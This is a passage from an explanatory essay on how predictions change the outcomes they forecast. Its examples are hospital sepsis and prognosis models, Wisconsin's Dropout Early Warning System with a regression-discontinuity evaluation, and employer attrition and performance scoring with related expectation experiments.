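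*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this problem by following patients whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. The German study covered 101 people at eight hospitals who were still in a coma after three days. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who went on to do well lacked normal pupil and corneal reflexes. But nobody with two or more warning signs in the first two weeks had a good outcome.

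This is reassuring about forecasts that combine several tests, but the study included few patients. Even if all 33 patients who did well had taken enough tests to count, zero errors among them would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 9 percent. Goetze and colleagues also excluded 39 patients because of early withdrawal. Their test results looked at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, which makes it less likely that many would have recovered. The doctors treating the 101 patients knew the test results, so a bad result could still have affected a patient's care.

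Some clinical trials now try to keep the forecast from causing the outcome. The protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, forbids doctors to withdraw life support because of a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial. An outside physician who does not know which treatment the patient received makes the forecast but gives no advice about withdrawing life support.

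### Alarms in daily use

Researchers have followed several hospital models for years after deployment, and the models usually become less accurate. It is much harder to show that the models' own success causes the decline.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four models at one healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed them. The sepsis alarm's AUC fell from 0.80 before deployment to 0.75 after the first six months of use, and its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.69. A slope below the ideal of 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. The average forecast also became too high, as one would expect if doctors were preventing some of the cases the alarm predicted.

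But Kopanitsa found that calibration got worse mainly as more of the model's input data went missing or arrived late. How often staff acknowledged or overrode the alerts was almost unrelated to calibration. This is some evidence against the idea that treatment caused the decline, although acknowledging an alert is not the same as treating the patient. The largest fall in AUC, from 0.86 to 0.79, was in an imaging model that shows radiologists a risk estimate and sends no urgent alarm. Kopanitsa warns that treatment prompted by a model can distort the outcomes used to audit it, but did not measure how much this happened or whether patients did better.

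The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million people for their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines 27.8 million of these scores. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores in December 2018, 18.4 percent were hospitalized or died in the following 90 days. That share was 15.7 percent for the December 2019 scores and 14.3 percent for the December 2020 scores. The AUC, a measure of how well the scores rank veterans by risk, stayed stable throughout.

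Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic, when fewer people went to the hospital and many visits moved to the telephone. But about two thirds of the decline had happened by March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to reach US hospitals. This version of the score went into use in January 2019, so the timing also fits the possibility that its forecasts helped doctors keep people out of the hospital. Many other things could have changed that year, and Kolla and colleagues did not test for feedback.

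A sepsis alert can also be self-fulfilling in the records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which 731 US hospitals use. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 while its alerts were live. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient's organs were failing and staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics "just in case" makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct, but prompt treatment that prevents organ failure makes this less likely.

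Neither effect can have been very large overall unless they canceled out, because the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level. But feedback could have affected the comparison with the model's first version, which did much worse, because only the new version triggered alerts during the study while the old one ran in the background. The study measured accuracy, not whether the alerts helped patients.

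### Forecasting what a treatment would do

A *prediction under intervention* is a forecast of what would happen if doctors took a stated action. The ordinary tumor model gives one number per patient, 50 percent for fast tumors and 70 percent for slow ones. It gives these numbers because everyone in the old records had radiotherapy. A prediction under intervention gives two numbers. For fast tumors they are 50 percent with radiotherapy and 30 percent without, and for slow tumors both are 70 percent. The difference between the two numbers is the benefit of treatment, which is 20 points for fast tumors and zero for slow ones. This supports the opposite of the policy the center chose.

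A forecast of survival without treatment can also stay accurate when the treatment policy changes. If the center stops treating fast-tumor patients, their survival falls to 30 percent, as the model predicted for untreated patients. Economists who followed Lucas also wanted forecasts that would hold when policy changed, so they tried to model what people would do under each policy.

The second number is hard to get because the center's records contain no untreated patients, just as a bank's records may show only one interest rate for each kind of borrower. A hospital with records of both treated and untreated patients may still be misled. If doctors gave ECMO to people who looked stronger in ways nobody wrote down, the treated patients would have survived more often even without it, and the model would overestimate the benefit.

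The safest source of data is a randomized trial of the treatment that recorded enough detail about each patient. Without one, analysts have to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. They can then give extra weight to patients who were treated even though doctors rarely treated similar patients. Another method, G-computation, fits a model to patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes, then predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment.

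None of these methods can check the assumption about missing facts. Nobody can check the forecast benefit for a single patient either, because each patient has only one of the two outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues add that the calculations may be too demanding for a bedside system that must respond immediately, and that results from one hospital may not hold at another.

### Trials and their costs

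Even a good forecast of treatment effects helps only if doctors use it well. The most direct test of whether it helps is a *cluster-randomized trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which wards, hospitals or doctors get the model. They then compare the outcomes of all patients in the two groups, whatever the model forecast for them. Randomizing whole wards also prevents doctors from seeing forecasts for only some of their patients and applying what they learn to the rest.

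In the tumor example, such a trial would find 50 percent survival with the model and 60 percent without it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 385 patients on each side if they randomized patients one by one. Randomizing groups takes more, because patients in the same ward resemble each other. The number grows by this factor:

1 + (patients per ward − 1) × correlation within wards

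With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 5, so the trial needs roughly 1,900 patients in each group. Most models have effects much smaller than ten points, so they need far larger trials. A trial can also take several years, and by then the hospital's patients, its treatments or the model may have changed.

Few hospitals have run such trials. In March 2024, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cited a systematic review that had found only one trial randomizing individual patients to test an early warning score. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists two larger trials, from later in 2024 or around then, with conflicting results. One,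 a cluster-randomized trial of a warning system called CONCERN, reported 35.6 percent lower mortality and 11.2 percent shorter stays. The other, in which hospital wards adopted a different warning system on staggered dates, found no change in mortality, length of stay or admissions to intensive care.

A trial of a model also tests how staff respond to it, so a finding of no effect can be hard to interpret. Amusa and colleagues describe a warning score that Duke University's hospitals introduced before 2019. It produced 175,357 alerts in a year, and nurses ignored 86 percent of them. Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change significantly, but that is weak evidence of what would have happened if the nurses had acted. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend recording how often staff follow a model's advice. If staff follow it closely and the model seems to be getting less accurate,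 that may be because treatment is preventing the outcomes it predicted.

### Monitoring patients instead of accuracy

A hospital that cannot run a trial can at least compare how its patients did before and after it adopted the model. This would have revealed the problem with the tumor model, since survival fell by ten points. The comparison takes little extra work, because hospitals already record deaths. But other changes at the same time could also affect the results.

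The COMPOSER sepsis alarm at the University of California, San Diego, is one example. In a 2024 study of 6,217 patients with sepsis, Amusa and colleagues report that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower in the five months after the alarm was introduced than in the 705 days before. That would mean 22 lives saved if nothing else had improved in the meantime, but the study had no hospital without the alarm for comparison.

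Comparing patients by how quickly doctors responded is riskier. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of another sepsis alarm, TREWS, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Doctors may have confirmed alerts faster for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognize and treat, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. Where a fixed cutoff decides who gets treatment, comparing patients just above and just below it can give stronger evidence.

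Kopanitsa suggests also monitoring the data that go into a model, such as how many blood tests are missing or late. These measures are available immediately and treatment has had less chance to affect them, whereas confirming that a patient had sepsis may take days or weeks. They can reveal that a model is running on bad data, but not whether it is helping anyone. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring framework, which covers how the system is running, its accuracy and its impact separately.

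Organizations can also test directly for feedback. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an algorithm that intervenes on a set number of cases and then gives a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions are changing outcomes. An organization can repeat the test in case the answer changes. If the answer were yes, a hospital would know not to take its accuracy figures at face value, but it would still have to find out whether patients were better or worse off.

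### What the rules ask for

Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2021 and 2023 and a 2023 paper from the European Medicines Agency. These documents recommend checking models after deployment, but they emphasize predictive performance, and feedback distorts the figures used to measure it. A hospital that checked only the AUC could keep the tumor model and drop the sepsis alarm.

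*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* cites a 2021 review which found that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Amusa and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025 and found that few of them described ongoing monitoring, and that regulators urged it without saying how to do it.

Reporting guidelines leave a similar gap. TRIPOD+AI lists what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. As of July 2025, according to Balcarcel and colleagues, it did not require them to report how the forecasts and the treatment that followed might affect the model's performance. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the Epic alarm followed TRIPOD+AI and measured the alarm's accuracy while doctors were acting on its alerts. In July 2026, Kopanitsa still found that such frameworks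 gave limited guidance on detecting when a model's performance declines in daily use, particularly when the model had influenced the outcomes.

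## A state's warnings about pupils likely to drop out

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to warn public schools which of their younger pupils might not finish high school on time. Like the sepsis alarm's predictions, these were meant to be self-defeating. The department said it predicted the future "in order to change course in the present", according to PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*. But a school has to wait four years or more to see whether an eighth-grader graduates, whereas doctors learn within hours whether a patient's blood pressure has fallen.

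In 2011, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction requested $20 million in grants for struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. Governor Scott Walker cut state funding for schools by nearly $800 million, including the money for the grants, and the department began piloting its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) the next year. About 6,000 pupils a year were dropping out of the state's public schools, according to the department's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*.

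### What the schools received

By 2015 the system covered 225,000 pupils in grades 6 to 9 at about 1,000 schools, according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections The State Role in EWS* (2015). Each pupil got a score from 0 to 100 that estimated their chance of graduating within four years of entering high school. The models used more than 40 facts about the pupil and the pupil's classmates. Those about the pupil included attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test scores, race, gender, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches.

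Schools saw a color next to each pupil's name. The color depended on a cutoff score of 78.5 and a margin of error, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. The margin was about 3 points for nearly everyone, so in practice pupils scoring below about 75.5 were red (high risk), those above about 81.5 were green (low risk), and those in between were yellow (moderate risk).

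The main users were high school counselors deciding which new ninth-graders to look at first. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction recommended, but did not require, that they start with the pupils marked red. If one of these pupils often missed school, it suggested a program to improve attendance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that schools got no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did.

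Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent groups of pupils whose outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, was trained on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Any effect of the warnings on pupils' outcomes would therefore take years to reach the training data. If warnings began in 2013–14, the first year for which scores are available, the first eighth-graders to receive them could not enter the training data until the 2018–19 model. No eighth-grade model before 2022–23 could have been trained only on pupils who had been scored.

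### Warnings that stayed accurate

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts with what happened to about 215,000 eighth-graders.

| Label | Approximate share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 83% | nearly 97% |
| Yellow | 6% | 83% |
| Red | 11% | just under 70% |

The scores had an AUC of 0.80, so they ranked pupils fairly well. But the system was meant to prevent the outcomes it predicted. If schools had helped most of the red pupils graduate, the red group would have graduated at nearly the same rate as the green one. When warnings stay accurate for years, it may be because nobody acted on them effectively.

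But this kind of accuracy only rules out very effective help. If help raised the red group's graduation rate from 65 to 70 percent, that would be a real achievement, but the group would still be 27 points behind the green one and the scores would still rank pupils well. The AUC fell from 0.86 in an earlier study to 0.80, which could be partly due to successful help or to differences between the pupils in the two studies.

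The scores were also too pessimistic, as more pupils graduated than they implied. This would be expected if the warnings worked, but the errors were too large for that to be the main reason. About 80 percent of white pupils with a score of about 35 graduated, and the schools' help is unlikely to have added 45 percentage points. The theorem that a model which stays calibrated has changed no outcomes can't be used to tell whether the warnings worked, because these scores were not calibrated.

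The errors also differed by race. Non-White pupils with scores of about 60 graduated 80 percent of the time. A counselor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were just as likely to drop out.

### Comparing pupils on either side of a cutoff

To measure what a red label caused, researchers need to know how red pupils would have done with a yellow one. They cannot simply compare the two groups, because red pupils were at higher risk to begin with. Perdomo and colleagues used *regression discontinuity*, a method that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. A pupil with a score of 75.4 was red and one with 75.6 was yellow, but an extra day's absence could easily have accounted for the difference. The method has three steps:

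1. Keep only the pupils close to the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues used those within one point of it, which left 1,888.
2. Fit one straight line to the graduation rates of the red pupils and another to those of the yellow pupils. The lines allow for the fact that graduation rates rise with the score even where the label stays the same.
3. Extend both lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them.

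As a formula, this is

chance of graduating = a + effect × red + slope × distance from the cutoff

where *red* is 1 for red pupils and 0 for yellow ones, and the slope can differ between the two sides. If the red line reached 85 percent at the cutoff and the yellow line reached 80, the effect would be 5 points.

A red label changed the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The paper reports this as "5%", meaning about five more graduates for every hundred pupils. A yellow label instead of a green one added an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. If a red label raised every recipient's chance of graduating on time by 4.8 points, about 340 more pupils would do so each year, out of roughly 65,000 in a grade.

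Before the study was published, The Markup reported that the study had found no effect on graduation. The Markup (2023) later wrote, more accurately, that the researchers could not rule out an effect of zero. They also could not rule out a gain of 10 points. With about twice as many pupils near the cutoff, the same estimate would have excluded zero.

Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that scores bunched on one side of the cutoff, which could have meant that someone had manipulated them. Pupils on the two sides also had similar attendance, family incomes and racial backgrounds. The estimate ranged from 5.7 points for pupils within half a point of the cutoff to 2.4 for those within two points, and every interval included zero.

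The result applies only to pupils near the cutoff. A pupil with a score of 30 might gain much more or much less from a warning. The method also compares pupils with different labels, not schools with and without the system. A counselor who read the scores instead of the labels would have treated 75.4 and 75.6 alike, and might have helped both pupils without producing a gap at the cutoff. Schools could also choose their own cutoffs.

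A gap could also appear without any overall benefit. If a school has one tutor and moves her from a yellow pupil to a red one, the red pupil may do better and the yellow pupil worse.

The researchers tried to limit the analysis to districts that used the system, but the log-in records began in 2018. By then all these pupils were already in high school, so some of the districts may not have used the warnings when they mattered.

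In a second test, Perdomo and colleagues trained one model to predict graduation from the facts about each pupil, and another from the same facts plus the DEWS score and label. If the warnings had changed outcomes, the second model might have done better, but the AUCs were 0.862 and 0.863. This is weak evidence that the warnings had no effect, because the facts almost completely determine the score. The test relied on small differences between each year's DEWS models to separate the effect of the score from that of the facts.

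### What schools did with the warnings

About two thirds of districts logged on at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, though a district could log on and download its list without doing anything to help the pupils on it. Larger districts and those with lower graduation rates logged on more often, perhaps because teachers in small rural districts already knew which pupils were struggling. The Markup informally surveyed districts and heard from 80 of more than 400. Of those 80, 38 percent said they used the predictions.

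Some schools did not know what to do with the list. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. Middle schools in the city of Racine used the scores to choose pupils for a program that included sending disruptive children to a separate classroom, so a red label there could have led to a separate classroom rather than tutoring.

Knowles, who had built DEWS, co-wrote *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016), which explored how warnings could lead to action. The paper focused on EWIMS, a program proposed for Wisconsin. Faria and colleagues (2017) tested an early warning program of that kind in a randomized trial of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with about 38,000 pupils. About half the schools were assigned to use the program.

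After a year, slightly fewer pupils in those schools were often absent. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also credits the program with fewer failed courses. Because the trial compared whole schools, it could detect help that reached pupils on both sides of a cutoff. One year was too short to show whether more pupils graduated. The schools also had serious difficulty putting the program into practice, so the trial provides little evidence of what well-organized help could achieve.

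Warnings can harm pupils if they lower teachers' expectations. Rosenthal and Jacobson's experiment suggested that children do better when teachers expect more of them, and a red label might have the opposite effect. The Markup concluded that DEWS may have negatively influenced how educators saw pupils of color, and pupils it interviewed called the labels stigmatizing. But nobody compared teachers' expectations of the same pupils with and without the labels.

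In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black high school students say they first heard of DEWS from a reporter. A label that pupils don't know about can affect them only through the adults who see it. If some teachers gave up on pupils labeled red while others helped them, the estimate of 4.8 points is the benefit minus the harm.

The Markup also reported that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. This error rate is a poor measure of a warning system. The system labeled pupils red when their estimated chance of graduating was below 78.5 percent, so many of them were likely to graduate anyway, and successful help would have made the labels "wrong" more often. The errors were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils, even though the scores underestimated White pupils' chances by more. Both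 can be true if many more Black and Hispanic pupils were labeled red, including many who went on to graduate.

Wisconsin no longer provides the scores. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts in a letter that it would pause DEWS and a similar system for college and career readiness from October 12, 2023, to explore tools that better met schools' needs. The department did not mention the research or the press reports in the letter. In August 2026 its website still had a notice that the data were unavailable and that the department was evaluating the future of both systems.

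### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state had needed to score pupils individually. They trained two new models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on 40,000 others. One model used all the data, including each pupil's test scores and attendance. The other used only facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes, so it gave all pupils at the same school the same forecast.

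The researchers then picked the 11 percent of pupils whom each model rated least likely to graduate on time, to match the share that DEWS labeled red. In the group chosen by the full model, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent in the group chosen by the school model. The rates were close because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by race and income, so pupils at the same school tend to have similar chances. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10 percent of the pupils who left without a diploma.

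Both groups contain about 4,400 pupils. If help adds 5 percentage points to each pupil's chance of graduating, it produces about 220 more graduates in either group, and using the individual scores adds no further benefit. This assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already nearly certain to graduate.

If help instead prevented one in eight failures to graduate on time, it would produce about 214 more graduates in the group chosen by the full model and 176 in the group chosen by the school model, so individual scores would be worth having. The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. Pupils chosen by the school model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. Nobody knows how well the help worked for different pupils, so we can't tell from the data which possibility is right.

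Choosing by school misses struggling pupils at good schools. About 10 percent of the pupils in the test were outside the school model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. But a state that chooses schools can pay for smaller classes and better buildings without labeling any child. The department had requested a similar grant program in 2011. Perdomo and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

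### Accurate forecasts and good outcomes

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) is a theoretical study of cases like this one. *Outcome performativity* means that a prediction can change the outcome but not the facts it was based on. A warning in eighth grade can change whether a pupil graduates, but not how often she missed school in seventh. This condition fits a single warning better than a series, because help after a seventh-grade warning can improve the attendance record used for the eighth-grade score.

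Kim and Perdomo point out that forecasting outcomes accurately can conflict with steering people toward good ones. In an invented example, a red label brings help to both pupils, Carla and Dan. The last two columns give the average squared error of a forecaster who knows the true chances.

| Pupil | Chance of graduating without a red label | With a red label | Error without a red label | Error with a red label |
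|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 70% | 80% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Dan | 30% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who chose labels to minimize error would give the red label to Carla but not to Dan, even though Dan would gain twice as much from it. Dan's outcome is easier to predict without the label, because he would then get no help and probably drop out.

Kim and Perdomo propose a model that would predict each pupil's chance of graduating both with and without the label. The same model can serve different goals. A school that wants more graduates would help Dan first, while one that wants accurate forecasts would help only Carla. The best training data come from randomly assigned decisions. DEWS, however, gave the same label to pupils with the same facts in the same year, so Perdomo and colleagues could compare only the pupils near a cutoff.

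### Changing outcomes and learning from them

Help that works also makes it harder to learn who needs it, as with the retrained sepsis alarm. A job center that predicts long-term unemployment and trains the people at highest risk has the same problem if the training works.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They prove limits on how much larger a model's error can be in the whole population than in the sample it learned from. In simplified form,

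limit = allowance for sample size + allowance for people whose data changed

The first allowance shrinks as the sample grows. The second depends on the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the predictions, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it if that share stays the same.

They illustrate the formula with German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded fact had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 percent. The limit came to about 0.30, measured in log loss, a measure of error that rises steeply for confident mistakes. The changed records accounted for 0.29 of this and the sample size for 0.01. A forecaster who gives everyone a 50 percent chance has a log loss of 0.69, so a margin of 0.30 is wide. The example does not measure feedback, because the researchers had no record of predictions that job centers had used.

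In a second example, Rodemann and colleagues simulated assigning training to between 1 and 50 percent of 41,585 people who had lost their jobs, starting with those at highest risk. They assumed that everyone trained found a job. The limit on the error rose as more people received training. The actual error could be much smaller, since the proof allows for a worst case in which people in the sample do what the model predicts and the rest of the population does the opposite.

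They advise keeping the first model, trained before anyone acted on its forecasts, and using the later data to estimate how many people respond to them. Wisconsin would have found this difficult because it replaced its state exams while DEWS was running, and the first model had been trained on the old ones.

The proof also assumes that the organization knows very little about how people respond to its predictions. A school district can learn more by recording who gets help and by filling some places by lottery when there are too few for everyone who needs one. It could then compare pupils who got help with similar pupils who did not, and keep learning even if the help was working. Wisconsin had the scores and the graduation records but no systematic record of the help pupils received.

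## Employers that score their staff

Employers use software to predict which staff will resign, how well people will perform and who could handle a more senior job. The resulting scores can change the outcomes they predict in two ways. A manager may treat an employee differently because of her score, and the employee may change her behavior if she learns it.

Hewlett-Packard was an early user of such scores. According to Eric Siegel's book *Predictive Analytics* (2013), its analysts estimated in 2011 how likely each of more than 300,000 employees was to resign. They called the estimate a "Flight Risk" score and let only a few managers see it. In 2019 Ginni Rometty, then the head of IBM, told CNBC that her company could predict with 95 percent accuracy who was about to leave, and that this had saved nearly $300 million in retention costs. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if IBM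 persuaded people to stay, its forecasts that they would leave did not come true, and it is unclear how the 95 percent figure counted them. The figure also means little without the resignation rate. If 5 percent of staff leave in a given period, a forecast that nobody will leave is 95 percent accurate.

Software that manages or judges staff has since become common. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which over 70 percent of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. These tools cover much more than forecasting, so far fewer firms could be predicting resignations or performance.

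The European Commission's *Employment* page uses hypothetical examples of such tools to explain the law. In one, a law firm scores its associates on billing hours, speed and responsiveness to emails, and uses the scores to decide who gets which client's work. In another, a tutoring platform suspends any tutor whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks.

### When a manager expects someone to leave

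A manager has a good reason to spend less on someone who will soon leave. Suppose a training course costs $3,000 and earns the firm $5,000 if the employee stays for the year. The employee has a 30 percent chance of leaving if she gets the course and 45 percent if she does not.

If her score is 30 percent, the manager expects the course to bring in 70 percent of $5,000, or $3,500, so he pays for it. If her score is 45 percent, he expects only $2,750 and doesn't pay. Whichever forecast he gets comes true, and retraining the model wouldn't change it. But under the second forecast, the firm loses more people and misses a course that would have paid for itself. The manager mistakenly treated the 45 percent as a fact about the employee, when it depended on his own decision. He needed a prediction under intervention, with one score if he pays for the course and another if he doesn't.

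Another manager might respond to the same score with a raise, which would make the forecast self-defeating. If a firm has managers of both kinds, their effects can cancel out in its accuracy figures, and the model will look harmless. The firm could detect these effects by recording how each manager responded to the scores.

The loop can run without a manager. In another of the Commission's examples, a retailer's software ranks workers for each shift by punctuality, ratings and how often they accept the shifts it offers. Low-ranked workers get less important shifts, possibly fewer of them, and a less predictable schedule. Declining a priority offer lowers their rank further. A parent who cannot find childcare at short notice might turn down one shift and then get a less predictable schedule that makes her turn down more.

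Forecasts of promotion potential often come from managers rather than software, and they can do harm even when they are wrong. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied about 30,000 management-track employees at a large retail chain. Women received higher ratings than men for performance but lower ones for potential, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the gap in promotions. The women went on to outperform men with the same potential rating, but their next potential ratings were still low. A model trained on this firm's promotions would correctly predict that women were less likely to be promoted, and the firm might mistake that for a forecast of how well they would perform.

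### Experiments on supervisors' expectations

Psychologists were testing whether a boss's expectations affect performance long before employers had scoring software. They call the benefit of high expectations the *Pygmalion effect*. In 1982 Dov Eden and Abraham Shani reported an experiment with 105 trainees on a combat command course in the Israeli army. They picked some trainees at random and told the instructors that these trainees had high command potential. Those trainees did much better than the others on objective tests. The instructors' expectations accounted for almost three quarters of the variation in scores, a share so large that it gives reason to doubt the result.

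Two meta-analyses published in 2000 pooled the results of earlier studies. Nicole Kierein and Michael Gold combined 13 studies of work organizations and found an average effect of 0.81 standard deviations, which would lift an average employee above about 79 percent of comparable colleagues. Brian McNatt combined 17 studies and found an average effect of 1.13 standard deviations, which would lift that employee above about 87 percent.

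Few employers should expect gains like these. Both meta-analyses found larger effects in military settings, among men, and among people whose supervisors had expected little of them at first. An army instructor controls almost everything about a trainee's day, unlike an office manager. In one of the few experiments in an ordinary business, Charlotte Sutton and Richard Woodman (1989) raised supervisors' expectations of sales staff in department stores and found no effect. Eden and colleagues later ran seven field experiments on workshops that taught managers to expect more of everyone, and the workshops had little effect.

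The effect also seems to depend on how well the supervisor already knows the person. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) found that in experiments like Rosenthal and Jacobson's, false information about pupils had almost no effect on their IQ scores if teachers had known them for more than two weeks. A score might therefore have the most effect on new hires, or on a team whose manager has just taken over.

Most of these experiments raised expectations, since researchers are reluctant to harm people by lowering them. A warning that someone will probably resign or perform badly lowers expectations. The closest evidence comes from Sasson Oz and Eden (1994), who told half of 34 military squad leaders that low scores on their soldiers' fitness test did not indicate a lack of ability. Low scorers in those squads improved more than low scorers in the other squads. The test was the same in both groups, so what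 an employer tells its managers about a score may matter as much as the score.

### People who learn what a model predicted about them

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) tested the second loop in an online experiment with 566 people. Every participant played the borrower in a game where an investor can keep 10 units of money or hand them to the borrower. If the investor hands them over, they triple to 30, and the borrower chooses how much to return. Hiring is similar because a firm commits to a new employee before it knows how hard she will work.

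Before the game, participants answered questions about themselves. A model used the answers to predict whether each would return more than 10 units, which would leave the investor better off. Bauer and Gill divided participants into five groups, one of which got no prediction. In the other four, the prediction came either from the model or from a rule based on human experts' judgments, and participants learned either that the investor had seen it or that the investor had not. Participants said how much they would return after each possible prediction before they learned which one they had received.

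| Source of the prediction | Had the investor seen it? | Units returned after a favorable prediction | Units returned after an unfavorable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 12.15 | 12.15 |
| Model | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Model | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

When the investor had seen the model's prediction, a favorable prediction raised repayments by 11 percent and an unfavorable one lowered them by 25 percent. The change came mainly from borrowers the model had misjudged. Naturally generous borrowers who learned of an unfavorable prediction returned 9.49 units instead of 13.73. Selfish borrowers with a favorable prediction returned 12.46 instead of 9.41. Predictions that matched a borrower's type had no significant effect.

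Disclosing the scores also made the model look more accurate. Its AUC was 0.603 in the group where borrowers knew the investor had seen the model's prediction, compared with 0.567 in the group without predictions, because some people's behavior had shifted toward the model's mistaken predictions. An employer that retrained on such data would build those mistakes into the next version.

Bauer and Gill propose two explanations. The first is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number or label one sees. A borrower who learns that a model predicts she will repay little may conclude that repaying little is normal. This would explain why predictions had an effect even when the investor had not seen them. The second is *moral wiggle room*, an ambiguity that gives people an excuse to be selfish. If the investor saw an unfavorable prediction and invested anyway, the borrower can tell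 herself that he does not mind losing the money. Borrowers in that position guessed that the investor expected only 5.79 units back, compared with 12.56 in the group without predictions.

Wiggle room cannot fully explain these results. When the unfavorable prediction came from human experts, borrowers guessed that the investor expected almost as little, 6.37 units, yet they returned 12.03. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw the investor's decision as kinder because they believed investors trusted experts more than models, though investors actually trusted both about equally. Another possibility is that people enjoy proving a human critic wrong.

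The finding about misjudged people is less secure than the overall effect. Bauer and Gill decided who was generous "by nature" from a survey question that predicted behavior correctly in only 63 percent of cases. They also asked each person for two answers, one per prediction, which may have encouraged people to make the answers differ. Investors went against an unfavorable prediction from the model in only 15 percent of cases, so the largest effect would arise in a minority of transactions.

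### Predictions that people neither follow nor clearly defy

A second experiment did not find the same shift toward the prediction. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) recruited 754 people for a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used age, income and similar facts to predict whether each person would give at most 25 percent, between 25 and 50 percent, or more.

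People who saw a prediction gave 31.5 percent on average, compared with 35.8 percent for those who saw none, but they were not significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range. In a third group, a human overseer decided whether each participant would see the prediction. Those who learned that the overseer had withheld it gave about 29 percent, so seeing a prediction can't be the only cause of the drop.

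Gorny and colleagues had expected people to defy the predictions, reasoning that people want to believe they have free will and may act against a forecast to prove it. The only subgroup that fitted this idea was people who scored high on *reactance*, the urge to push back when one's freedom seems under threat. When they saw a prediction, they moved almost 4 points further below the predicted range. The researchers found this by splitting the data after the main tests, so the result needs to be replicated.

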